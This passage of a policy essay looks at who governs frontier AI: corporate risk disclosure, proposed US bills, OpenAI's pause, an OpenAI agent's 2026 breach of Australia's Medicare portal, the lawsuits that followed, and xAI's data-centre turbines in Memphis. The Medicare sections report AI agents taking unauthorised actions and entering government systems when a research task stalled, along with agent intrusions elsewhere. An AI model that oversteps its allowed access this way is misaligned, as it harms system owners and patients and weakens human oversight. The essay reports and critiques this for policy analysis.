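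Investors with broad portfolios might still press developers to protect others. A pension fund that owns shares in Anthropic probably also owns shares in banks and hospital chains, which lose money when hackers break in. It should want Anthropic to take precautions that cost Anthropic less than they save the rest of the portfolio. In the example above, a fund that owned the same share of every company affected would want the developer to spend the $10 million. At Anthropic, such funds have little power to insist on this, because the founders' company can outvote them on general matters. They can decline to buy the shares, but the sale in November raised a record sum, so the warnings evidently didn't deter many investors.

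### What the largest companies say about AI risk

Anthropic's 80 pages are unusual. In *Unmitigated?*, the companion to their survey of experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what 200 of the world's largest listed companies say publicly about AI risks. They took the 100 largest by market value in December 2025 and a random 100 of the next 900. They searched 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of the 24 risks in the survey. A language model made the first classification, and human reviewers checked each result.

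Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. That implies about 65% for companies ranked 101 to 1,000.

Five risks made up over half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and devaluation of human creativity. Hardly any company mentioned power centralisation or the competitive pressure to deploy AI at the expense of safety, although experts had ranked both among the most severe risks. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

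This pattern roughly fits the idea that companies disclose the risks that could cost them money. Discrimination and privacy have had laws, regulators and lawsuits for decades, while no court fines a company for concentrating power. Companies in sectors that experts considered more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it, but those that experts held most responsible for dealing with a risk were not. Companies therefore seem to report dangers to themselves more readily than dangers they create for others. The study didn't test that explanation, and companies may simply copy the headings in one another's annual reports.

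A company may manage a risk well without disclosing it, or describe the risk well and do nothing about it. The researchers gathered most of the documents in January and February 2026, before the summer's agent incidents, so companies may disclose more in newer reports. The researchers also sampled by market value, which excluded companies that weren't publicly listed then, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

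Saeri and colleagues want standard reporting, and they cite Britain's requirement that listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions as a precedent. Those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with their European peers, so transparency can change companies' behaviour even when the people they harm are strangers. But the law required that reporting, and emissions are much easier to measure than the chance that a model will misbehave.

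### The case for private governance

One good argument for private governance is that governments are slow. Ball, who proposes letting government-approved private bodies certify developers, estimates that more efficient algorithms and cheaper computing together cut the cost of an expensive capability to about a tenth within a year. If a regulator needs two years to write a rule, many more people will be able to build what it covers by the time it is finished. Several certifiers could try different methods at once, and the government could keep the ones that worked. A certifier could also pass developers safety information that antitrust law might prevent them from sharing with each other directly.

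In return, Ball offers developers legal protection only against tort claims, meaning claims for injury or damage, that arise when a customer misuses a model. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. If a model broke into a computer system without any customer telling it to, the system's owner could presumably still sue the developer.

The companies' planned authority would answer to no government and seems likely to be the only one of its kind, so it lacks the public supervision and competition among certifiers that make Ball's plan attractive. Competition also carries a risk, because developers may favour the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could choose among the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings turned out far too generous. Ball's plan includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business.

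Supervision also helps keep careful companies from losing business to careless ones. One advocate of supervised self-regulation argues in Lawfare that it has handled such collective action problems in finance for nearly a century. A voluntary body is less effective because careless companies can stay out.

OpenAI provided the best evidence for self-government nine days before the White House lunch. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October, so it was still in force when Brockman signed the commitment. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns.

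Eleven days is a real loss of time, and no public procedure in the United States could have stopped the work as quickly. OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. Systems are reviewed before they move from research to staff use, and again before public release.

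OpenAI itself decided both to pause and to resume. No American law required it to pause or to seek approval before resuming. A company is often the right one to decide to stop, since it sees the problem first. Restarting is different, because there is usually time for someone else to check the repairs, and the company loses money every day it waits. Self-policing also depends on the company noticing the fault, but outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered that its agents had got into American government websites earlier in the year.

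### Three proposals in Congress

Trump still opposes federal legislation, but members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would survive. The table includes the Joint Commitment for comparison:

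| | Who may stop a model | Who sees the evidence | Who is liable | Role for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commitment (signed) | the developer | its staff, auditor and board | no change to existing law | none |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | the federal regulator | the regulator, through evaluations | no new rule reported | none reported |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | the regulator, whose approval is needed before release | the regulator, through evaluations | no new rule reported | none reported |
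| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | the regulator, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | government evaluators inside the companies | developers, for their models' unintended actions against third parties | could claim compensation |

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a model without a fixed standard to measure it against. This is flexible, but it could make decisions hard to predict and easy to challenge in court. The MONITOR Act puts more of the burden on the developer. A short-staffed regulator delays a model if its release needs approval, but might let a dangerous model through if the regulator has to act to block it.

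The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling the gap in the market. Its evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could spot problems before outsiders were harmed, and its liability rule would make developers pay for outsiders' losses when a model does something unintended. That rule is compatible with Ball's proposal, which would protect developers when customers misuse a model.

The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, by which time the leading developers will probably have replaced their current models several times. Victims would still need to find out which developer's model had harmed them before they could make a claim.

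Compensation also comes after the harm. In American nuclear licensing, people whose interests a reactor may affect can ask for a hearing before the regulator grants the licence. That works partly because the people most at risk live near the reactor. A frontier model might affect almost anyone, and a regulator could hardly hear them all. Congress could instead give a public advocate access to the evaluators' evidence and the right to challenge a release on behalf of people who don't yet know they are at risk.

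## The breach of Australia's Medicare portal: who was told and who could act

On 19 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent got into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI says it had not authorised. Australia's prime minister told the public about the breach 97 days after it happened.

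No one seems to have lost money or privacy, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor, so the breach is weak evidence about how much damage agents do. It shows much more clearly who finds out, and who can act, when a developer's experiment reaches people who never dealt with the developer.

### Ninety-seven days

In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) adds some of the missing details. The dates below are in Australian time, but Albanese puts the breach on 18 June, the date in the United States.

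| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
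| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |

OpenAI went up to 54 days without noticing what its agent had done. It then kept the discovery to itself for at least 29 days, and the public learned of it 14 days after the email. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face hack in July led it to review its billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.

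OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a full account, and now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In early September Sam Altman met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, who says Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had known about it for weeks, though it is unclear whether Altman did.

OpenAI's five-paragraph email went to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. This was a strange way to tell a government that the company's software had broken into its health portal, but the government was slow too. Its security staff took five days to alert the Signals Directorate, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. By then, according to Information Age, government staffers were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before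 they were ready to.

### What the agents retrieved

On 28 September, in OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for the breach and for its handling of it. It named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June:

| Agency | What OpenAI says its models retrieved | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | internal files, credentials and aggregate Medicare statistics | 10 September |
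| Victorian Department of Health | reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | 10 September |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | website settings, logs and metadata | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | statistics that appear to have been public | 24 September |

OpenAI says its models did not access individual records at any of the four. In the Medicare portal, a patient's prescriptions would appear only as part of a total. OpenAI's claim about individual records rests on its own investigation and on what the government says it believes. Neither has released the agent's logs, and OpenAI's account has changed once. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a post 18 days later it said the model had retrieved some. OpenAI may have discovered this in between rather than hidden it, but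 outsiders can't check either version.

Experts also disagree about whether "hack" is the right word. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived copies of the portal and suggested that the agent may have done little more than the site allowed. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that the matter was unclear. OpenAI later gave a fuller account, and the events it describes sound more like an intrusion.

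OpenAI's agents reached many places besides Australia. Görgen lists the websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a further intrusion on 20 September, weeks after OpenAI announced new safeguards. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. OpenAI later notified Australia of a sixth government site there, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic has disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia, but told a parliamentary committee that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

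### What the government did

Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). His government set up a taskforce, commissioned a review and referred the matter to parliament's committee on AI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to that committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not appear (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), and an Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who stays in California.

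OpenAI also offered the agencies technical help and credits from its $1 billion Daybreak fund. It set up an Australian taskforce on AI cyber risk, which should finish its work by the end of the year (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's official report, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, called the timing and method of OpenAI's notice "inadequate". It also criticised the government. The reviewers found that the government's procedures for cyber incidents worked for malicious attacks, but that officials were unsure how new this incident was and so didn't consider its policy implications early on. The reviewers also thought that the market rewards developers for building more capable systems quickly, and that regulation should make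 the incentives for safety equally strong.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on developers that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Officials will also consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply when a model behaves harmfully and its company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

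The legislation is due in 2027, and its details could still change. The review only advised the government to "consider" mandatory reporting. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would be qualified to test the models and investigate incidents. The question is fair, because hardly anyone in Australia has worked on a frontier model.

### What a patient could have done

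Suppose a woman in Ballarat, Victoria, uses a prescription cream for eczema. Her prescriptions are counted in the totals the agent was looking for. The table shows what she could do after the actual breach, and what she could have done if the agent had copied her records.

| Means of intervention | Against whom | After the actual breach | If the agent had copied her records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Services Australia | no duty to tell her | a duty, if serious harm was likely |
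| Regulator | Services Australia, perhaps OpenAI | no personal data for the privacy regulator to investigate | an investigation and possible penalties |
| Contract claim | nobody | no contract | no contract |
| Negligence claim | OpenAI or Services Australia | no damage to claim for | possible, if she could prove damage and its cause |
| Vote | the Australian government | yes | yes |
| Change of provider | nobody | no alternative to Medicare | no alternative to Medicare |

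Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation that holds personal information to tell people when a breach of that information is likely to cause them serious harm. The duty does not cover totals, because they are not personal information. If the agent had copied her records, Services Australia would have had to notify her, but it could not have done so before 11 September because it did not yet know about the breach.

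Even then, the agency might not have told her promptly. Auditors found that it took 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of the 165 data breaches it reported between mid-2018 and mid-2025, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days was shorter than any of those 117 delays. Services Australia is a public body with a legal duty and a regulator to enforce it, so private control is only part of the patient's problem.

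The privacy regulator had no personal data to investigate and Australia had no AI regulator, which left the police. Computer crime laws generally depend on what a person knew and intended, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant the agent to enter the portal. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. His cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said the law should leave no room to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

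The patient could not sue for breach of contract. If she uses ChatGPT, her agreement with OpenAI covers only her own use of it, not what other agents do to Medicare. She has no contract with Services Australia either, because her right to Medicare comes from legislation.

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, but she would have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care, was careless and caused her damage. Australian courts don't usually count distress as damage unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. OpenAI could also blame the agency for leaving the portal open. Saeri and colleagues divide responsibility into the ability to deal with a risk, the obligation to do so, and causal influence, meaning the harm happens if that party does nothing. By that definition both organisations share responsibility, though only OpenAI could have kept its agent off the internet.

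An Australian court can hear a claim against a foreign company over damage suffered in Australia. But if the company refused to pay, the patient would have to ask a court in California to enforce the judgment. Learning of the breach late would also make her case harder, because she would be starting three months after the event and the best evidence is in OpenAI's logs.

Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy without proving financial loss. The invasion must be intentional or reckless; carelessness is not enough. If the agent had copied her records, her lawyer would want to know why OpenAI ignored its staff's concerns before the Hugging Face hack. According to the New York Times report that Görgen cites, managers told employees who complained about weak monitoring that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

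People are also unlikely to sue over small losses, even when the total is large. Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to ANAO, the national audit office. If an agent cost each of them A$100, the total would be A$2.75 billion, yet no one would hire a lawyer to recover A$100. Australian law allows class actions for this reason, and seven people with related claims can start one, but they first have to find out that they have a claim.

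Australians' right to vote has probably achieved the most so far, since ministers who must face an election promised a regulator within seven weeks of telling the public about the breach. But Australians can vote only for or against Australian politicians, while the officials with the most power over OpenAI answer to voters in California and the rest of the United States.

Changing provider would not have helped the patient. When hackers stole data on 9.7 million people from the private insurer Medibank in 2022, its customers could move to another insurer. She could likewise cancel a ChatGPT subscription, if she had one. But Medicare has no competitor, and the government would still have her Medicare history even if she bought private insurance.

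All of these means apply after the event. To object beforehand, she would have had to know that OpenAI was testing agents on the live internet and that one of them had an assignment about skin medicines in Victoria.

### Power over strangers

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), Marciniak, of the University of Gdańsk, argues that the danger to human rights is greatest when four conditions coincide: a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, decisions are opaque, and effective review is unavailable. Marciniak does not treat concentration itself as a rights violation, but is concerned that a company's private decisions start to work like public rules for people who can't negotiate, leave or appeal. The article is about the European Union, but the conditions are general enough to test against the Australian case.

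Medicare meets the first two conditions because it is an important service that nobody else provides. But the Australian government provides it, and the patient can vote that government out and can often challenge its decisions in a tribunal or court.

The other two conditions fit OpenAI. Outsiders did not know what the agents were doing, and OpenAI alone decided what counted as an incident worth reporting. It told the Institute of Health and Welfare last because the activity there fell below its disclosure thresholds. It has not explained those thresholds. Görgen says that days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI published its own reporting protocol with a list of incidents that omitted the Medicare case. Nobody outside the company could review those choices when it made them.

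So all four conditions hold, but not for the same organisation. Marciniak is describing those who depend on a provider, such as a hospital whose records are tied to one company's cloud. The patient in Ballarat doesn't depend on OpenAI for anything. She was exposed to its decisions without even a customer's weak bargaining power.

Australia could buy a similar model from several other companies, but only OpenAI knew what its agent had done in June. For 29 days it was the only party that could have told the government, and it is still the main source for the claim that patients' records are safe. More competition among developers would not change this, and might lead more companies to test agents on other people's websites. Marciniak also thinks competition policy is not enough by itself and calls for enforceable access to review and remedy.

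### What the lawsuits could win

People in the United States have already sued over the Hugging Face intrusion. Görgen attributes the suit to a legal advocacy organisation, and it is probably the class action that Duball describes. The plaintiffs cite a California computer fraud law that lets the owner of a computer system or data seek compensation and a court order against someone who knowingly gained access without permission.

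The hard part is likely to be proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because the agents' behaviour seems to have surprised it. If a court does find OpenAI liable, Services Australia could bring a similar claim in OpenAI's home state, where enforcing a judgment would be simple. Late notice would not defeat the claim, because the three-year time limit can run from when the damage is discovered. The patient would still have no claim, because she owns neither the portal nor the statistics.

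A more ambitious suit followed on 12 November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. As evidence, they cite statements by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, warnings that critics regard as free advertising.

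An order of this kind could stop a training run before anyone is harmed, which a claim for compensation can't do. It would also protect Australians without an Australian having to appear in court. But such an order is unlikely. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they have lost money or property, and judges sometimes decline to apply that law when doing so would mean setting economic policy. Halting frontier AI would be a major economic policy decision.

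Winning would create its own problem, because a few unelected organisations and one judge would have settled a question on which hundreds of millions of people disagree. The subscribers suing over an alleged pact to slow down want roughly the opposite result from a court in the same state.

If a lawsuit by outsiders survives the early stages, the company must answer their allegations and hand over documents, including the unpublished logs. The plaintiffs can force a decision, although the judge makes it.

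### A duty to report

Australia plans to introduce mandatory reporting, which could prevent another late email. If OpenAI had had to report within 15 days of 12 August, as California's SB 53 requires for critical incidents, the government would have known two weeks sooner. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and under that deadline the government would have known 24 days sooner. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because reporting deadlines usually run from the moment a company discovers an incident.

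Australia's law would therefore need to require developers to monitor their agents in real time and keep the logs. Otherwise, a company that monitored its agents less carefully would have less to report. An existing Australian rule gives operators of critical infrastructure 12 hours to report a significant cyberattack, but it applies to the operator that was attacked, which can't report an attack it hasn't detected.

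The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as critical under SB 53, which covers the loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. Even if it had, the report would have gone confidentially to Californian officials. A useful rule for Australians would require the company to send the report to the owner of the affected system and to an Australian public authority, at an address that someone reads. It would also set a deadline for telling the public, because the patient heard nothing during the 14 days after OpenAI sent its email.

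A regulator that receives a report can use whatever other powers it has, and a person who learns of a harm in time can go to court. Without the report, both may act too late, though the report itself gives nobody the power to decide anything. The White House commitment, which came five days after Albanese's disclosure, gives the people affected neither a report nor any power to decide.

### Asking the public for rules

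Developers have also asked people how models should behave. The best-documented attempt is *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, a joint project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. It tested what would happen if the public wrote the "constitution", the list of written principles that Anthropic partly uses to train its models. In this training, the model compares two possible answers, picks the one that better fits a principle, and learns from many such choices.

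About 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, used an online platform called Polis to make suggestions and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 35 votes per person. The researchers kept the statements that drew support across groups with different opinions, merged duplicates and reworded the results as instructions for a model. About half of the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic did.

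The researchers then trained two small models, identical except for the constitution. They did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. The experiment therefore answers one practical objection, that rules written by ordinary people would ruin a model.

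The project left Anthropic in full control, however. Anthropic and its partner decided whom to ask, what to ask and how to edit the answers, and nothing obliged the company to use them. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the project, on disability rights. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules, but it too decided which suggestions to accept.

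These exercises let people give their views, which can be worthwhile, and the disability principle may have improved many conversations. But both companies asked how a model should behave, whereas the question in Australia was whether to run an experimental agent on the live internet with weak monitoring. OpenAI didn't need a survey to learn that people object to that. To give the public some power over such decisions, a company would have to ask people about them and commit to following the result, or at least publish its reasons for rejecting it, and no developer has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

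### Countries with no frontier developer

Like most countries, Australia can't inspect OpenAI's head office, where American law governs most of what happens. Görgen complains that the rest of the world is absent from the meetings where American companies and officials decide who will have authority over the models. Yet the agents' tasks can lead them into computer systems in other countries. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had also made crude attempts to get into Library and Archives Canada.

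The main thing such a country can withhold is access to its customers. Australia's planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). The threat of losing that access should influence OpenAI, which wants Australian business, but it would have less effect on a developer that sells nothing in Australia, whose agents could still reach the country's websites. The model that breached the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI and not for sale, so the law will have to cover what a company does in its own laboratory as well as what it sells.

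Most governments also have little leverage over AI developers because their markets are small. Suppose, hypothetically, that complying with a country's rules costs a developer $20 million a year. A country where it earns $500 million a year can insist on compliance, but the developer would do better to leave a country where it earns $5 million. If ten of these smaller countries adopted one rule and accepted the same reports and tests, leaving would lose the developer $50 million a year, so it might comply.

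Some countries can also use their land and electricity to gain influence over frontier companies. Australia's new laws may tighten oversight of data centres and require companies to report breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). PM&C instead advises the government to attract more of the frontier companies' research and training to Australia to "maximise leverage", and suggests exchanging staff with them.

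Both ideas would bring expertise that Australia lacks. They could also weaken its bargaining position, since a government that has courted a company's investment may be slow to fine it, and officials who expect to work there may be even slower. Australia can at least take that risk, because it has a capable cybersecurity agency, a close alliance with Washington and a prime minister who can phone Altman. A poorer country whose health portal received the same email might have had nobody to confirm the flaw, and its leader's complaint might not have produced an apology.

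## Data centre neighbours in Memphis and elsewhere: a group with some legal power

People who live beside a data centre can intervene in ways that the patient in Ballarat could not. They can ask to see its permits, speak at hearings, photograph the site from the air, sue over its exhaust and vote against the officials who approved it. Residents of Memphis, Tennessee, and its suburb Southaven, Mississippi, have used most of these methods against xAI (now SpaceXAI) since 2024. They have changed how the company powers its Colossus data centres, but they haven't stopped it from building more.

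### From Memphis to Southaven

In June 2024 the Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI would build a giant supercomputer in the city, after officials negotiated privately with the company for months. Residents then noticed rows of gas turbines at the site, which became Colossus 1. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. A plant that could emit large amounts generally needs an air permit that limits its pollution.

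*Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives the opponents' account of what followed. It was published by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit legal group that represents several of them. In August 2024 SELC asked the county health department for the turbines' permits, and there were none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken two weeks later showed more than 30 in operation.

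Hundreds of people attended a permit hearing that month, and everyone who commented opposed the permit. But xAI removed the unpermitted turbines only after the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave formal notice in June that it would sue. In July the county approved the other 15 turbines. It required equipment that reduces their pollution, according to Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable*. A county board later dismissed an appeal against the permit as moot.

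One notice of a lawsuit had achieved more than ten months of letters and photographs had, but xAI could go elsewhere. On 16 July 2025, the day SELC filed the appeal, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, just over the state line from xAI's next data centre, Colossus 2. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* cites a senator's letter that quotes an xAI manager describing the plan as copy and paste from Colossus 1.

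The grid could not deliver enough electricity in time for Colossus 2, so xAI again brought in turbines on trailers. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company that these could run for up to a year without air permits because they were mobile and temporary. The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed, and in January 2026 it repeated its decades-old policy that such machines need a permit, as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports. xAI then said it was running 27 turbines. The state regulator counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July, when the plant could generate about 1,775 megawatts.

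xAI also applied to install 41 permanent turbines. Nobody spoke in favour at a three-hour hearing in February, and the regulator approved the permit three weeks later. Environmental groups are challenging it.

### The lawsuit and the order to remove the turbines

The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting down Colossus 2's power source would threaten national security. A Pentagon official said under oath that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work.

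On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the department could join the case but not end it, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, the other legal group representing the NAACP. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department has also filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit.

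Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss on 30 October. She did not consider the turbines "mobile sources" and did not think the state regulator's view bound the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, but the ruling removes one of the company's main defences.

Fines alone would probably not deter the company. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines in its complaint counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the turbines' 495 megawatts of capacity would support $14 million to $16 million of revenue a day. Revenue isn't profit, but a company in a hurry might well prefer to pay the fine. The NAACP has therefore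 also asked for a court order to shut down the unpermitted turbines, which matters more than the fines.

At the end of July, SpaceXAI agreed with the state regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Larkin, 2026, *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center*). It shut off the first 11 a month later (SuperTalk Mississippi, 2026, *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center*). The victory was limited, because the agreement seems mainly to hold the company to the twelve months that the regulator had always allowed. The first turbines arrived in August 2025, so their exempt year was ending anyway, and the 42 added in 2026 can stay into 2027. SpaceXAI may still run the 41 permanent turbines.

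*Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that the new sites were due to start operating in November and December. Before Elon Musk announced them, Harress's newspaper had asked eight Southaven officials about one of the sites, and none gave an answer.

### What the turbines have done to the air

The published emission figures, mostly from the plaintiffs, are for what the turbines could emit, and actual emissions depend on how hard they run. The NAACP's complaint gave a figure of about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for 27 turbines. A motion in May gave 2,508 tons for 33 turbines, and in October Earthjustice gave more than 5,000 tons for the plant. The figures rose roughly in line with the growth of the fleet.

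Measurements of the air are harder to interpret. University of Tennessee researchers analysed satellite data for TIME magazine and found that peak nitrogen dioxide near Colossus 1 rose by about 79%, according to Oil & Gas Watch. SELC's timeline cites a TIME article for a rise of only 3%. Both figures may well come from the same analysis, with the smaller one being the average. If so, nitrogen dioxide rose sharply on some days but little on a typical day, though satellite data can't show whether the turbines or another nearby source caused the increase.

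The American Lung Association gave the counties around Memphis and Southaven an F for smog in 2022–2024. xAI arrived in mid-2024, so the grades mostly show that the air was already bad. That makes further pollution more harmful, but it also makes xAI's contribution harder to prove.

Gaffney describes a constant drone in nearby houses despite a $7 million sound wall, and residents have sued separately over the noise.

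### How often neighbours win

The Memphis dispute is one of many. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 such projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, along with 843 opposition groups in 49 states. Data Center Watch belongs to an AI intelligence company, 10a Labs, and sells its detailed reports.

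Many local governments have temporarily stopped considering new data centres. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, counts the bans and moratoria passed since 2023, most of them in 2026. By 7 October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The newsletter Interconnected tracked only 183. The totals differ partly because some trackers include permanent bans or expired pauses.

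States have moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In July New York became the first state to impose a pause, which stops environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*. Texas and Oregon froze some permits in the autumn.

Residents can vote out officials who approve data centres, as they did with several council members in Festus, Missouri, according to the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before*. The article argues that the backlash threatens investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs. Its concern has some merit, because a town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise, while the people who would have used the computing power or worked on the building have no vote there. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are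 not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use the time to gather data and involve residents.

### Why neighbours can act

A developer can train a model without asking anyone, but it can't build the data centre that way. Each of the things a large site needs usually involves a public decision:

| What the site needs | Who usually decides | What a neighbour can do |
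|---|---|---|
| Land | city or county | speak at a zoning hearing, vote against councillors |
| Permission to pollute the air | county or state agency | comment, appeal, sue |
| Water and drainage | utility or state agency | comment, appeal |
| Electricity from the grid | utility and state commission | question the utility's plans at a hearing |

These procedures also force companies to disclose information. At a hearing in Louisiana in October, the utility Entergy acknowledged that ordinary customers might have to pay part of the roughly $20 billion cost of powering a Meta data centre. Entergy had earlier said that Meta would cover the costs.

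The harm is also easy to locate. People nearby can hear the turbines, and when the mayor gave the wrong number of them, SELC was able to count them from an aeroplane. The evidence of the Medicare breach, by contrast, was in OpenAI's own logs.

Congress has already given people like these residents the right to sue. Under the Clean Air Act, a group must first give the polluter and the authorities 60 days' notice, so that the company can fix the problem or the government can step in. If neither happens, the group can go to court. It must show that the pollution affects its members but, unlike someone suing for negligence, it doesn't have to prove that the turbines made a particular person ill. Any fine goes to the US Treasury.

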